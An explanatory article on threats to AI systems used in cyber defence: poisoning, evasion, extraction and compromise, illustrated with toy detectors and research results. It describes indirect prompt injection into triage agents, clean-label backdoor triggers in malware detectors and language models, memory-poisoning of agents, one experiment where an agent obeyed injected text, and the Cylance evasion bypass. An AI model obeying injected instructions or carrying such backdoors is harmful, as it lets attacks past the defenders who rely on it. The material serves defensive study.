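# Threats to AI systems that do security work: poisoning, evasion, extraction, compromise, bias, opacity and non-compliance

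## What security AI systems do and where the list of threats comes from

A security AI system is any artificial intelligence that detects, assesses or responds to threats against an organisation's computers and data, or that checks whether the organisation follows its own rules and the law. Spam filters and intrusion detectors that learn from examples have done this work for more than two decades. Newer systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can search records and take action as well as assess threats. NIST, the US standards agency, lists threat detection, threat analysis, automated incident response, risk management and security policy as opportunities to use AI in cyber defence. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes language-model systems for sorting alerts, reconstructing attacks, spotting scam websites and drafting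 security policies.

An attacker who misleads a security AI system removes a safeguard, and one who takes it over may also gain its powers. The system can also fail without an attack, for instance by protecting some machines less well than others. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a guide to managing these risks, treats securing AI and defending with AI as separate areas of work, but an AI system that guards a network falls under both.

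### The path of one suspicious file

Suppose an employee saves an email attachment to a laptop. Endpoint protection, the software on each computer that looks for and stops malicious activity (such as antivirus), examines the file. Much of this software now contains a detector, a trained model that labels a file, message or event as malicious or benign. The detector measures features of the file, such as its structure and the system functions it calls, and computes a score from them. Its developers have fitted the scoring to a large collection of labeled files. The software blocks the file if the score is high and lets it run if the score is low. This file scores in between, so the software raises an alert.

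The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems and handle alerts. The SOC also collects logs, which are time-stamped records of logins, program starts and network connections, and stores them where analysts can search them. An analyst first does tier-1 triage, deciding whether to close the alert or escalate it to a colleague for deeper investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) reports that analysts at large organisations process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that only a negligible fraction are real break-ins.

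One common check is to look the file up in VirusTotal, a service that checks files and web addresses against more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists. Anyone can submit a file. VirusTotal's *How it works* explains that the service shares results with the submitter and with the companies whose scanners took part, and that those companies use the results to improve their products. A VirusTotal verdict can therefore influence detectors used by people other than the submitter.

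Language models have begun to take over this routine. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes them as virtual analysts that query logs and put an alert in context. The software company Elastic uses them in its own SOC. Fixed database queries close the obvious false alarms, specialised language-model agents investigate the rest, and a final agent writes the verdict into a case file before a human opens it. Elastic Security Labs' *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* reports that this saves at least 27 minutes on a half-hour investigation. The company keeps the fixed queries because a language model can invent facts, reason differently from one run to the next, or follow malicious instructions in the data.

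The last step in the file's path is a response. Elastic Security Labs' *From Alert Fatigue to Agentic Response* describes another Elastic design, in which an automated workflow looks up file hashes (short fingerprints that identify a file) in VirusTotal and passes the results to a triage agent. Similar workflows can isolate a machine (cut it off from the network). A security AI agent is a security AI system that is built on a language model and can take actions such as running commands or blocking accounts. Some agents already act without human approval. The trade outlet SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports on a commercial agent designed to contain attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself when its confidence is high.

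Language models open a route of attack that older detectors did not have, because they receive their operator's instructions and the material they should examine through the same channel, as text. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that the model reads, and the model treats it as an instruction. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, call the injection indirect when it comes from a third party, through a document or web page, rather than from the model's user. In the example, the attachment could carry the text, and so could any log entry that records something the attacker typed. An injection that would make a chatbot give a wrong answer can make an agent, which has tools, run an attacker's code or send data out of the network. Vassilev and colleagues found no mitigation that fully protects against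 injection, and suggest that designers assume it can happen wherever a model reads untrusted material.

Language models can also triage alerts badly when nobody is attacking them. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity containing a multi-stage attack. They gave language-model agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack, and let them search the logs before closing or escalating each one. Of five common ways to organise the model's reasoning, the best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. Many of these misses came from empty searches. When an agent's searches for surrounding activity returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts, even though an empty result doesn't show that an alert is harmless. One method had the agent review its own decisions, which corrected 16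 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

The researchers then built a system that uses separate agents to investigate, challenge and judge, and that requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. That version missed 3.1%. Comparing the designs is informative because they all ran on the same alerts with the same underlying model. The absolute rates are less informative because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts.

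### How often an alert is right

A detector can flag a harmless item as malicious (a false positive) or pass a malicious item as harmless (a false negative). Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts, because malicious events are rare.

Take 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alerts. It also flags 0.1% of 999,900 harmless events, which makes about 1,000 false alerts. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alerts are real, or about 9%. Bayes' theorem gives the general form. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alert:

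P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I)]

The left-hand side is the chance that an alert is real. When P(I) is one in ten thousand, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false-positive rate is tiny. Catching every malicious event would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would raise it to about half.

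The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the thing being tested for is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out its consequences for security, using a hypothetical site with a few dozen users, 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions a day that touch ten records each. If the detector never misses an intrusion and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms are real. At one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson wrote that at this point "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

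Axelsson's claim about people was the weaker part of his argument, because he knew of no experiments on security staff. He relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

Language-model triage is meant to filter out false alerts after the detector has raised them, but it can also dismiss real attacks. The results that Tsegai and colleagues report for their redesigned system imply that it wrongly escalated about 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts. If its error rates carried over to the 1,099 alerts in the example, which is a generous assumption, analysts would receive about 108 cases, 96 of them real, instead of a queue in which nine-tenths of the alerts are false. Three real attacks would be among the closed alerts, compared with 40 under the best of the five common approaches.

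### MAESTRO and its seven threats

Security engineers use threat modelling, the practice of listing in advance how a system could be attacked or fail, to decide where to spend effort. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, a post for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, Ken Huang (2025) reviewed six established methods and judged that they leave gaps when applied to AI agents. Microsoft's STRIDE, for example, covers spoofing, tampering and four other classic threats, but Huang argues that it does not address attacks on the learning process or the unpredictability of agents. Huang, who runs the company DistributedApps.ai and co-chairs the Alliance's working groups on AI safety, proposes an alternative called MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome.

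MAESTRO divides an AI agent and its surroundings into seven layers. Layer 1 is the foundation model, the core AI that the agent runs on. Layer 2 covers the data operations that feed the model, layer 3 the software frameworks for building agents, and layer 4 the infrastructure that everything runs on. Layer 5 covers evaluation and monitoring. Layer 6, security and compliance, is "vertical", meaning it cuts across all the others. Layer 7 is the ecosystem, where agents interact with users, businesses and one another.

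Huang attaches a premise to Layer 6: it "assumes that AI agents are also used as a security tool". The products described above bear him out. From that premise he derives seven threats:

- Data poisoning: attackers corrupt the training or operational data of a security agent, so that it misidentifies threats or raises false alarms.
- Evasion: attackers disguise malicious activity so that the agent does not detect it or respond properly.
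- Compromise: attackers gain control of the agent and use it to do harm or to switch off other defences.
- Regulatory non-compliance: the agent breaks privacy law or another standard, through misconfiguration or poor training.
- Bias: skewed judgements lead to unfair security practices and leave some systems without adequate protection.
- Lack of explainability: nobody can tell why the agent decided as it did, which hampers audits and the search for the cause of a failure.
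- Model extraction: attackers reconstruct the agent's model and use what they learn to get past it.

The list is a set of threats for engineers to consider. Huang describes each one in a single sentence and doesn't give cases or measurements or rank the threats by likelihood, so the evidence has to come from other sources. He also refers to "agents" throughout, while much of the research on poisoning, evasion and extraction concerns detectors that cannot take action.

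Several of these threats recur in other layers. Poisoning and model theft, for example, both appear under the foundation model and data operations. Layer 6 adds a focus on what the attacked system does, because poisoning a malware detector lets malware through, whereas poisoning a shopping assistant spoils its recommendations. A later playbook, also called MAESTRO, uses the framework and draws on guidance from the software-security group OWASP, but its Layer 6 covers access control, identity management and policy enforcement instead.

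### The older map of attacks on machine learning

Researchers had been studying three of Huang's threats, poisoning, evasion and model extraction, for almost twenty years before he published his list. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks on learning systems along three axes, using a network intrusion detector as their running example. They distinguished an intrusion, which targets a computer, from an attack, which targets the learner that should detect the intrusion.

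The influence axis separates causative attacks, which alter the training process through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe the finished system without affecting its training. The specificity axis runs from attacks that aim to get one particular intrusion accepted to attacks that aim to get any intrusion accepted. The third axis is the type of security violation. Integrity attacks produce false negatives. Availability attacks produce so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes useless, and the administrator may turn it off.

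Because malicious events are rare, an availability attack needs only a small increase in the false-positive rate to make a detector's alerts hard to use. In the example of a million events, raising that rate from 0.1% to 1% would leave the same 99 true alerts among about 10,000 false ones, even though the detector would still catch 99% of malicious events.

Vassilev and colleagues keep much of this structure, sorting attacks by the stage of the system's life and the attacker's goal, and add the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to submit inputs and see answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Black-box attacks are the most practical because they need only the access that ordinary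 users have. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

The NIST taxonomy adds privacy to integrity and availability, and privacy covers secrets about the model as well as about the people in its data. This separates two threats on Huang's list, evasion and extraction, that Barreno and colleagues would both class as exploratory. Evasion is a loss of integrity because it makes the detector give a wrong answer, while extraction is a loss of privacy because it reveals how the detector reaches its answers.

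| Threat | Stage | What the attacker needs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training, or later if the system relies on stored data | Influence over that data | Integrity or availability |
| Evasion | After deployment | Control over the item under inspection | Integrity |
| Extraction | After deployment | Answers to queries | Privacy, in the sense of the model's secrets |
| Compromise | Usually after deployment | Text that the agent reads, or an ordinary break-in | Any of the three |

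Compromise fits the scheme least well. The NIST taxonomy covers hijacking an agent by prompt injection, but Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform the AI runs on to conventional cybersecurity. A stolen administrator password gives an attacker the same control over a security agent as prompt injection does, so the distinction matters little to the agent's owner.

The table leaves out bias, lack of explainability and non-compliance because they can arise without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use, and Huang attributes non-compliance to misconfiguration and poor training. An attacker could still create a bias by poisoning, or look for an existing one and operate from the machines that the detector monitors least well.

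### Why defenders are a special case

Security AI systems handle hostile input routinely, while most other AI systems receive it only occasionally. A malware detector examines files that criminals wrote, and a triage agent reads logs whose contents intruders can influence. This helps explain why security systems were early targets of poisoning and evasion. The first poisoning attacks that Vassilev and colleagues record targeted the automatic generation of worm signatures in 2006 and spam filtering in 2008. Spam filters were also among the first targets of evasion, in 2004.

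Security AI systems also differ in the privileges they need. Endpoint protection must be able to inspect every file and stop any program, and an agent that responds to account theft must be able to lock people out. Limiting those permissions reduces the damage a hijacked agent can do, but it also limits what an uncompromised one can do during an attack. An email assistant also reads text from strangers, and a coding agent may also have wide permissions, but security systems routinely combine untrusted input with wide permissions.

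The owner of a poisoned or evaded detector may also not notice that it is failing. People complain about false positives, but a false negative produces no alert. Tsegai and colleagues point out that even an alert, once triage has closed it, may get no further review, which leaves the attack free to continue. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, which they called speculative. After each round of training, the defender would run the detector on a special test set of known intrusions and their variants, and treat an unusual number of misses as a sign of tampering. This can only show whether the detector has become worse at catching the intrusions in the test set, so it could miss a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants by poisoning and that acts only when a chosen trigger is present.

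## Poisoning: corrupting what a security system learns from

Poisoning corrupts data that a system learns from or stores, so that its later judgements change. Evasion shapes one input so that an unaltered system misjudges it. Unlike evasion, poisoning has an effect that outlasts the input that caused it. If an attacker disguises a malicious file and the detector passes it, the attack is evasion, because the detector itself hasn't changed. If the attacker's files enter the training data and the retrained detector then passes other malware, the attack is poisoning. Evasion leaves the defender with one wrong verdict to correct, but cleaning up after poisoning means finding and removing the bad data, retraining the system, and reviewing the verdicts issued in the meantime.

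Suppose a log line contains text meant to persuade a triage agent that an alert is harmless. The attack is evasion by prompt injection if the agent closes the alert and keeps nothing, but it is poisoning if the agent saves the line to a memory that it consults for later alerts. *MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on defending agents' memories, likewise distinguishes prompt injection, which needs access to each interaction, from memory poisoning, in which one bad memory can affect every related query in future sessions. A false entry in a threat-intelligence feed (a shared list of addresses and files known to be malicious) is also poisoning, even though nobody retrains a model, because it keeps producing wrong verdicts until someone deletes it.

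MAESTRO blurs this distinction because Huang counts the manipulation of "operational data" as poisoning. Operational data could mean the records that an agent stores and consults, which fits the test. It could also mean the log line the agent is currently reading, in which case most evasion would also count as poisoning.

### Why defenders learn from attackers

Malware changes, so vendors have to retrain their detectors on recent samples, which attackers write. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a training pipeline in which security companies get files from sharing platforms such as VirusTotal, with labels based on antivirus engines' verdicts. A vendor needs tens to hundreds of millions of labeled files. Harmless software is especially hard to cover, because organisations run custom programs and many versions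 of popular ones. Screening all these files takes specialist staff and tools, and the volume makes it very difficult.

A new detector also inherits the mistakes of the engines that labeled its training data. Dataset builders disagree about how many engines must flag a program before it is labeled malicious. In EMBER, a public dataset drawn from 1.1 million Windows programs, each file labeled malicious had been flagged by at least 40 engines. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) labeled an Android app malicious if at least four engines flagged it and harmless if none did, and discarded apps flagged by one to three.

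This pipeline also constrains attackers, who can submit files but cannot directly label malware as harmless. Much of the research therefore studies clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned file is correctly labeled. The attacker submits harmless files and relies on what the detector will learn from them.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Trust Under Siege* (2026), write poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another. Let T be the defender's ordinary training data and D the data that the attacker adds:

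Attacker: choose D to maximise Gain(f_D)

Defender: f_D = the model f that minimises Error(f, T ∪ D)

The defender trains a model on all the data as usual, not knowing that D is hostile. The attacker chooses D by predicting what that training will produce. Solving for the best D exactly takes a lot of computation, because each candidate requires a new round of training, so attackers in these studies often train a stand-in model of their own.

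A toy detector shows how the two levels interact. Its training set has 10,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless files. A suspicious system call appears in 9,000 of the malicious files and 1,000 of the harmless ones, a ratio of 9. An odd but harmless marker in the file's layout appears in 10 files of each kind, a ratio of 1. For each new file, the detector multiplies the ratios of the features present and flags the file if the product exceeds 1. Malware with both features scores 9 × 1 = 9, so the detector flags it.

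Now the attacker submits 100 harmless files that carry the marker and make no suspicious call, and all 100 are labeled correctly. After retraining, the marker appears in 10 malicious files and 110 harmless ones, so its ratio drops to 1/11. Malware with both features now scores 9/11, or about 0.82, and gets through, while malware without the marker still scores 9. Using 0.5% of the training data, the attacker has planted a backdoor triggered by the marker, and tests on ordinary malware would not reveal it.

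The number of files an attacker needs depends heavily on the choice of marker. For this marker, 81 files would have been enough, but one that already appeared in 1,000 files of each kind would have required more than 8,000. Rare markers require fewer files, but a rare marker that suddenly turns up in a hundred new files is also easier to spot.

An attacker who poisons a detector's training data may want to reduce its overall accuracy, create a backdoor that lets chosen malware through, or cause so many false positives that the owner stops trusting the detector and switches it off.

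### Backdoors for chosen malware

Severi and colleagues trained detectors on 600,000 EMBER files, half of them malicious. To choose a trigger, they used an explanation method, which estimates how strongly each feature pushes a detector towards a verdict. One trigger set eight of the 2,351 features to particular values. The researchers added it to 6,000 harmless files, 1% of the training set, and retrained a detector. It caught fewer than 3% of the malicious files that carried the trigger. Before the attack, it had caught all of these files. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

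That attacker knew the model and could alter any feature. In working Windows programs, the researchers' method could alter only 17 features. With that restriction, the detector still caught 56% of malware carrying the trigger in one set of runs. An attacker who also lacked the target model and had only a fifth of the training data reduced detection by about 11% with 1% poison and about 40% with 4%. Adding the trigger also broke some of the malware. When the researchers ran the altered samples, 61% to 66% still behaved maliciously.

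A backdoor that protects any malware leaves a large trace in the model. Yang and colleagues reasoned that malware authors have little incentive to protect anyone's work but their own, and designed a trigger that works only for one family of malware. Their attack searches for a trigger that minimises

5 · loss(own malware + trigger → harmless) + loss(other malware + trigger → malicious) + loss(harmless apps + trigger → harmless) + λ · (size of trigger)

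Each loss is large when the detector's verdict differs from the one after the arrow. The weight of 5 prioritizes the attacker's own malware, and λ keeps the trigger small. The algorithm approximately solves the two-level problem by alternating between improving the trigger and retraining a local copy of the detector on poisoned data.

The researchers tested the attack on 149,534 Android apps from 400 malware families and a large pool of harmless software. They poisoned 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps. For ten target families, the trigger got 74% to 98% of previously detected samples past the detector. It also worked for 9% to 66% of other families' malware, so the attack was only partly selective.

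It was still good enough to hide the backdoor. The strongest defence the researchers tried trains thousands of clean and backdoored models and learns to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 against an ordinary backdoor and at most 0.56 against the selective one. When the researchers built the trigger into real apps from three malware families, 79% to 93% of the malware evaded detection. The apps dated from 2015 and 2016 and were split at random instead of by date, so the study doesn't show how long such a backdoor would last as software changes.

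How practical these attacks are depends on whether the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of files. For a vendor with 10 million files, 1% is 100,000 uploads, which might attract attention. In the toy example, the attacker needs a fixed number. Even with ten times as many ordinary files, 81 would still be enough, provided the marker still appeared in only 10 files of each kind.

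Language models seem to behave similarly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

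SOC analysts would notice gibberish, so another experiment in the same study is closer to what an attacker would want. The researchers fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. Neither experiment involved security work, so it is unknown how many poisoned documents would make a triage model close certain alerts. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch languages, which suggests that retraining can partly undo the damage.

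### Wrong labels and general loss of accuracy

Evasion can turn into poisoning when a vendor trains a detector on files that fooled someone else's. Košťál and Jureček (2026) simulated this in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. They took malware that automated tools had modified to look harmless, added it to a detector's training data, and labeled some or all of it as harmless, as a fooled detector would. They trained 99 detectors for each of two datasets, varying the modified malware from 0.1% to 20% of the training data and the share of it labeled harmless from none to all.

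On the first dataset, adding 0.5% of fully mislabeled samples raised the share of modified malware that got past the detector from 26.1% to 92.8%. The detector's F1 score, which combines how much malware it catches with how often its alarms are right, stayed at 0.9960, so a vendor that tested only on ordinary files would have seen no change. When at most 10% of the same samples were mislabeled, adding them reduced the share of modified malware that got through in nearly every run.

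The size of that jump is less reliable than its direction. The first dataset covers only 17 malware families with many similar samples, and a detector trained on it caught 27.5% of the malware in the second. On the second, more varied dataset, 72.9% of the modified malware got through before any poisoning, so poisoning had less protection to remove. Wrong labels still weakened the detector further once they were common enough.

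There is one well-known case outside the laboratory. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records that researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples had 74% to 98% similar code and the same compile time, and the researchers found that a code-rewriting program had produced them from one original. Some of the variants did not run but still received the family's label. An early text of the case, preserved in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, adds that several vendors began to classify the files as that ransomware and that the files poisoned the data used to identify it.

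This case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown and gives no references, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the account without adding any references. The case shows that an outsider could get broken files labeled as ransomware on a platform that vendors learn from. But neither source describes a file that a detector later misjudged because of the mutants, so the case does not show that any detector got worse. Nobody has established that the attacker was trying to make detectors worse.

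Lan and colleagues tested the missing step, whether polluted labels damage a detector trained on them. They put small fragments of known malware into harmless Android apps, where the fragments never ran. On average, 20 antivirus engines flagged each altered app. The fragments were real malware, but the malicious label was wrong for the app as a whole. Three widely used feature extractors ignore the part of the app that held the fragments, so a detector in training saw what looked like harmless software with a malicious label. In experiments on 40,000 apps, poisoning 1% of the training data reduced detectors' performance by 15% at settings that keep false positives rare.

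### Poisoning that causes false alarms

The same technique can make a detector flag one chosen product as malicious. Lan and colleagues submitted altered clones of a harmless app, and the retrained detector flagged the original while its overall performance remained steady. The clones made up only 0.015% of the training data, or at most six apps in a set of 40,000. A competitor could use this attack to damage a rival's reputation, and the researchers suggest that a state could use it to censor software.

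Unlike one false alarm about one product, a flood of false alarms can hide the true alerts. Malicious events are so rare that a small rise in the false-positive rate can be enough to do this. Lan and colleagues showed that an attacker can cause false positives through the labels alone. The attack also depends on the owner responding by switching the detector off, which they did not measure.

Security systems built on language models can be poisoned without retraining, through the rules they write for themselves. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) studied SED (Self-Evolving Defense), which protects an AI agent by learning from attacks. After each task, a judge model decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another model writes a rule to prevent a repeat, and SED stores the rule for later tasks.

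In a simulated Slack workspace, the researchers hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent complied, and the judge correctly marked the episode as harmful. The resulting rule was often too broad, treating membership changes themselves as suspect instead of forbidding only those that come from untrusted content. Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate membership and invitation tasks across ten runs. After a single poisoned episode, it completed 18 (36%), and in a second batch of runs it completed 52%. It still completed every unrelated task, and it blocked the original injection in all 60 attempts.

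The attacker made the defence stricter but no easier to get past. Five more direct attacks on SED failed, including attempts to store malicious instructions in its rules, crowd out useful rules and fool the judge with forged evidence. The bad rule stayed in memory during later normal use, but its effect faded and success on legitimate tasks recovered to about 60–65%. SED's performance could also suffer without an attacker, because the judge sometimes marked legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful.

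The attack works only if the agent first follows the hidden instruction. Three recent models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted the injections the researchers tried, so SED had nothing to learn from. The study covers one defence and mainly one kind of task, and the agent that the defence protects is a workplace assistant, not a SOC analyst.

Other work on agents' memories concerns general-purpose agents, and its figures should be interpreted with caution. *SMSR* (2026) cites an attack in which 10 poisoned entries in a store of 110 accounted for 48% of what the agent retrieved. It also notes that a store already full of legitimate memories dilutes such attacks, so a SOC agent with years of case notes may be harder to poison than a new one. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier studies for assuming that the attacker can reach the memory or the agent directly.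 It also criticises another attack for requiring the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. Outsiders do have one realistic route to a security agent, because its job includes reading text they wrote.

### What the defences cost

A vendor can guard against poisoning by recording where each sample came from and training only on samples from trusted sources. This would have excluded most of the poisoned files in these studies. It would also exclude the unusual harmless programs that vendors use public feeds to find, and a detector that has never seen such programs is likely to flag them. New malware often arrives through the same untrusted channels, so the detector would miss the chance to learn from it too. The vendor can instead give samples from unknown submitters less weight, but then the detector learns more slowly from all new submitters.

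Label checks help against wrong labels. In Košťál and Jureček's experiments, reducing the mislabeled share to 10% turned the poison into useful training data. But label checks do nothing against Severi's or Yang's backdoors, where every label is already correct. Requiring more engines to agree can help but also has drawbacks. Lan's altered apps would easily have passed a threshold of four engines, while a strict threshold excludes malware that few engines recognise yet, which a detector needs most. Košťál and Jureček mention 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first, so a vendor that took its labels on the first day would have labeled them all harmless.

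Filters that look for suspicious patterns in the training data can catch correctly labeled poisoned files, but they also discard harmless ones. Severi and colleagues tried three filters on two attacks, one with a conspicuous trigger and one whose trigger imitated combinations found in ordinary software. Each attack used 6,000 poisoned files among roughly 300,000 harmless ones.

| Filter | Conspicuous trigger: poisoned files removed | Conspicuous trigger: harmless files removed | Blended trigger: poisoned files removed | Blended trigger: harmless files removed |
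|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 204 | 8,927 |

Isolation forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, removed all of the conspicuous poison and discarded about 4% of the harmless files. Against the blended trigger, it found only 3% of the poison, while clustering discarded more than a third of the harmless files and still missed most of the poisoned ones. But the blended attack was also weaker. The poisoned detector still caught 83% of trigger-carrying malware, compared with 56% under the conspicuous attack. Filtering therefore has some value even when it misses the poison, because it pushes attackers towards less damaging triggers. These results slightly overstate how well the filters work, because the researchers assumed that the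 defender knew the attacker would use the most influential features. When isolation forest searched all the features, it found only about 1% of the poison.

A vendor can also hold out trusted data and test each new version of the detector on it before release, much as Barreno and colleagues proposed. This would reveal a general loss of accuracy, but the unchanged F1 score in Košťál and Jureček's experiment shows that it can easily miss narrower damage. They found the damage because they also tested on modified malware. A held-out set can reveal narrow damage, such as a backdoor, only if it contains the kind of file that the attacker cares about. Trusted files also take expert time to verify, and they go out of date as malware changes.

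Delaying retraining allows time for wrong labels to be corrected as more engines learn to recognise a new file. But with a 30-day wait, the detector has not trained on any malware family that appeared in the past month. None of these studies measured this trade-off. The wait does not help against correctly labeled poison, which has no wrong label to correct. A vendor could delay only the harmless labels from unknown submitters and train on confirmed malware at once, but Lan's attack uses false malicious labels, which would then enter training without delay.

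For systems that write their own rules, Noor and Jiang tested two safeguards that act before SED stores anything. The first shows the rule-writing model a similar legitimate request alongside the attack. The second generates legitimate requests, checks whether the new rule would block them, and narrows the rule if so. Under poisoning, the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks was 52% without a safeguard, 82% with the first and 88% with the second. With a different agent model, the rates were 44%, 72% and 60%, so the first safeguard did better. Neither safeguard let the injection back in. The second safeguard adds model calls for each new rule. In some of the remaining failures, the rule was correct but the agent applied it too cautiously.

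Agents with general memories face a broader version of the problem. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that aggressively saving and retrieving memories improves an agent's performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities to poison the agent. A SOC could require an analyst to approve each memory before the agent stores it, though these reviews would use up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

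## Evasion of trained detectors

Evasion leaves the detector alone and changes the item under inspection. Write z for a malicious file, φ(z) for the list of features that the detector measures from it, and s for the score that the detector computes from those features. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold t. The attacker looks for a change T such that

s(φ(T(z))) < t, while T(z) still does what z did

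An attacker who is unsure how the detector behaves can aim for a score well below t. Without the second condition the problem would be trivial, because an empty file also gets a low score.

### Why programs are harder to disguise than pictures

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between changing an object's list of features and changing the object itself. It calls the set of possible lists the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space.

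A neural network computes a picture's features from its pixels by smooth formulas, so an attacker can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change the network's score. The altered pixels still make a valid picture.

No formula turns an altered list of a program's features back into working software. Many programs share the same list, and some lists match no program. An attacker might calculate that spyware would evade the detector if it made no network calls, but the spyware needs those calls to send out what it steals. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem and set four conditions for a real attack. The attacker must have a way to make the change automatically. The program must keep its behaviour, which the attacker has to check with tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. The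 result must look plausible to a human analyst. The change must also survive any cleaning done before the detector sees the program. One earlier attack on Android detectors added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions, and a defender could undo this by removing permissions that the app never uses.

Changing real code also has side effects. To add one harmless-looking feature, an attacker may have to copy a working piece of another app, which brings other features with it. These obstacles slow attackers down but don't stop them. Using transplanted code, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded a well-known Android detector and a version of it that other researchers had hardened against evasion. They worked with 170,000 apps, and disguising an app took a few minutes of computing on average.

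### How harmless content outweighs malicious signs

A linear detector scores a program by adding up points for its features. Suppose one gives a program 3 points for reading stored passwords, 2 for hiding part of its own code and 2 for contacting an unfamiliar server. It subtracts half a point for each feature common in harmless software, such as the text of a help menu, and flags any program with 4 points or more.

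A piece of malware with all three suspicious features and no harmless ones scores 7. The attacker cannot remove those features without breaking the malware, but adding seven harmless ones lowers the score to 3.5. The malware now passes and does everything it did before. If each addition also has a side effect that raises the score by 0.2, the net reduction is only 0.3 per addition, and the attacker needs eleven additions.

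The detector subtracts points for harmless features to avoid flagging legitimate software. A legitimate backup tool, for example, might read stored passwords, hide part of its code and contact an unfamiliar server, and so also start at 7. If it has ten harmless features, it scores 2 and passes. A developer could limit the deduction to 2 points so that the disguised malware would never score below 5, but the backup tool would then also score 5 and become a false positive.

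### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber demonstrated this kind of weakness in CylancePROTECT, a commercial endpoint protection product that used a neural network to score files. They found that the model was strongly biased towards one video game, and that adding text from the game's files to malware was often enough to get it past the model. SC Media attributed the bias to developers who had marked the game's files as safe, perhaps to prevent false positives.

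Estimates of the bypass's success rate differ. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the researchers as saying it worked for all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that coordinates reports of software flaws, gives the reported rate as about 85% in its notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), and adds that Cylance's own tests found 50%. Even at 50%, an attacker would need only about two attempts on average, and the CERT Coordination Center judged that unsophisticated attackers could use the bypass.

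BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, disputed the researchers' description of the bypass as universal, saying the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The product also monitored memory and scripts, so a file that passed the model could still have been stopped when it ran. Within days the company added checks for tampering, removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, and changed the model to detect when a few features had too much weight. The last fix resembles the limit on deductions in the toy example.

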